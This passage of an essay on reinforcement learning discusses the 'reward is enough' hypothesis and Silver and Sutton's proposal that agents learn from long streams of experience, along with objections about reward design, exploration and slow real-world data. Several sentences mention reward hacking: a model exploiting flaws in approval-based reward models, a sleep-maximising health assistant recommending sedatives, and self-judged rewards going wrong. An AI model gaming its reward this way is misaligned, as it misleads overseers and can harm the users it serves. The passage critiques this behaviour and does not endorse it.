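One of their examples is a squirrel, whose reward might be to avoid hunger. To get enough food, it has to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its supplies, plan for winter and mislead other squirrels that might steal from it. It does not need a separate goal for each ability, because in a rich environment they all help it avoid hunger. By the same reasoning, an agent that had to earn reward in a sufficiently varied world would develop intuitive physics and causal models because they help it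 do so. Lake and colleagues could accept this, since they claim that people have such models but don't rule out that a machine could learn them.

The weakness of the hypothesis is that it includes no estimate of how long the process would take. Evolution, which its supporters could cite as an example, needed hundreds of millions of years and countless animals. Silver and colleagues conjectured that a good enough RL agent could develop these abilities in practice, but acknowledged that they had no guarantee it would do so efficiently.

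In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that human data is running out as a source of progress, and that an agent limited to it cannot discover what no person knows. They propose that future agents learn from long streams of their own experience, lasting years instead of a single conversation, and act in the world through more than text. Their rewards should come from measurable consequences rather than from people's opinions of their answers. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep over many months.

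The most basic objection is that somebody has to supply the reward. Atari games provide a score and mathematics problems have right answers, but most of life has neither. A health assistant that maximised hours of sleep might recommend sedatives. Silver and Sutton propose that a network should combine many measurements into one reward and adjust the combination according to whether the user is satisfied. This is sensible, but it still relies on human judgement, and a model trained on people's approval can learn to exploit flaws in it, as DeepSeek found with its reward models. Letting the agent judge its own success avoids the need for human judgement, but with the results seen in Pokémon Crystal.

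An agent also can't learn from a reward until it finds it. DreamerV3 never got the chicken across the road in Freeway, and MuZero had the same trouble in Montezuma's Revenge. Curiosity helps, but the world contains endless novelty with no value, such as the changing pattern of leaves on a tree. People narrow the search using what they already know. This can make them miss rewards, such as those around the princess, but a learner without such knowledge could spend a lifetime on details that don't matter. Pretraining is currently the main way to give a machine the same advantage. Even AlphaProof, the mathematical system that Silver and Sutton cite as an example of learning from experience, started with about 100,000 human-written proofs before it generated 100 million more.

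Experience is also slower and harder to gather outside a simulator. Ye and colleagues estimate that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play as many as AlphaZero did in training. A computer can play that many games in hours, but a robot arm cannot move a thousand times faster than normal, and it wears out or breaks things while it learns. World models such as Dreamer's reduce how much real practice an agent needs, as long as they are accurate. A drug trial can take years to return a single reward, and more computing power will not speed that up until somebody can simulate a patient well enough to replace the trial.
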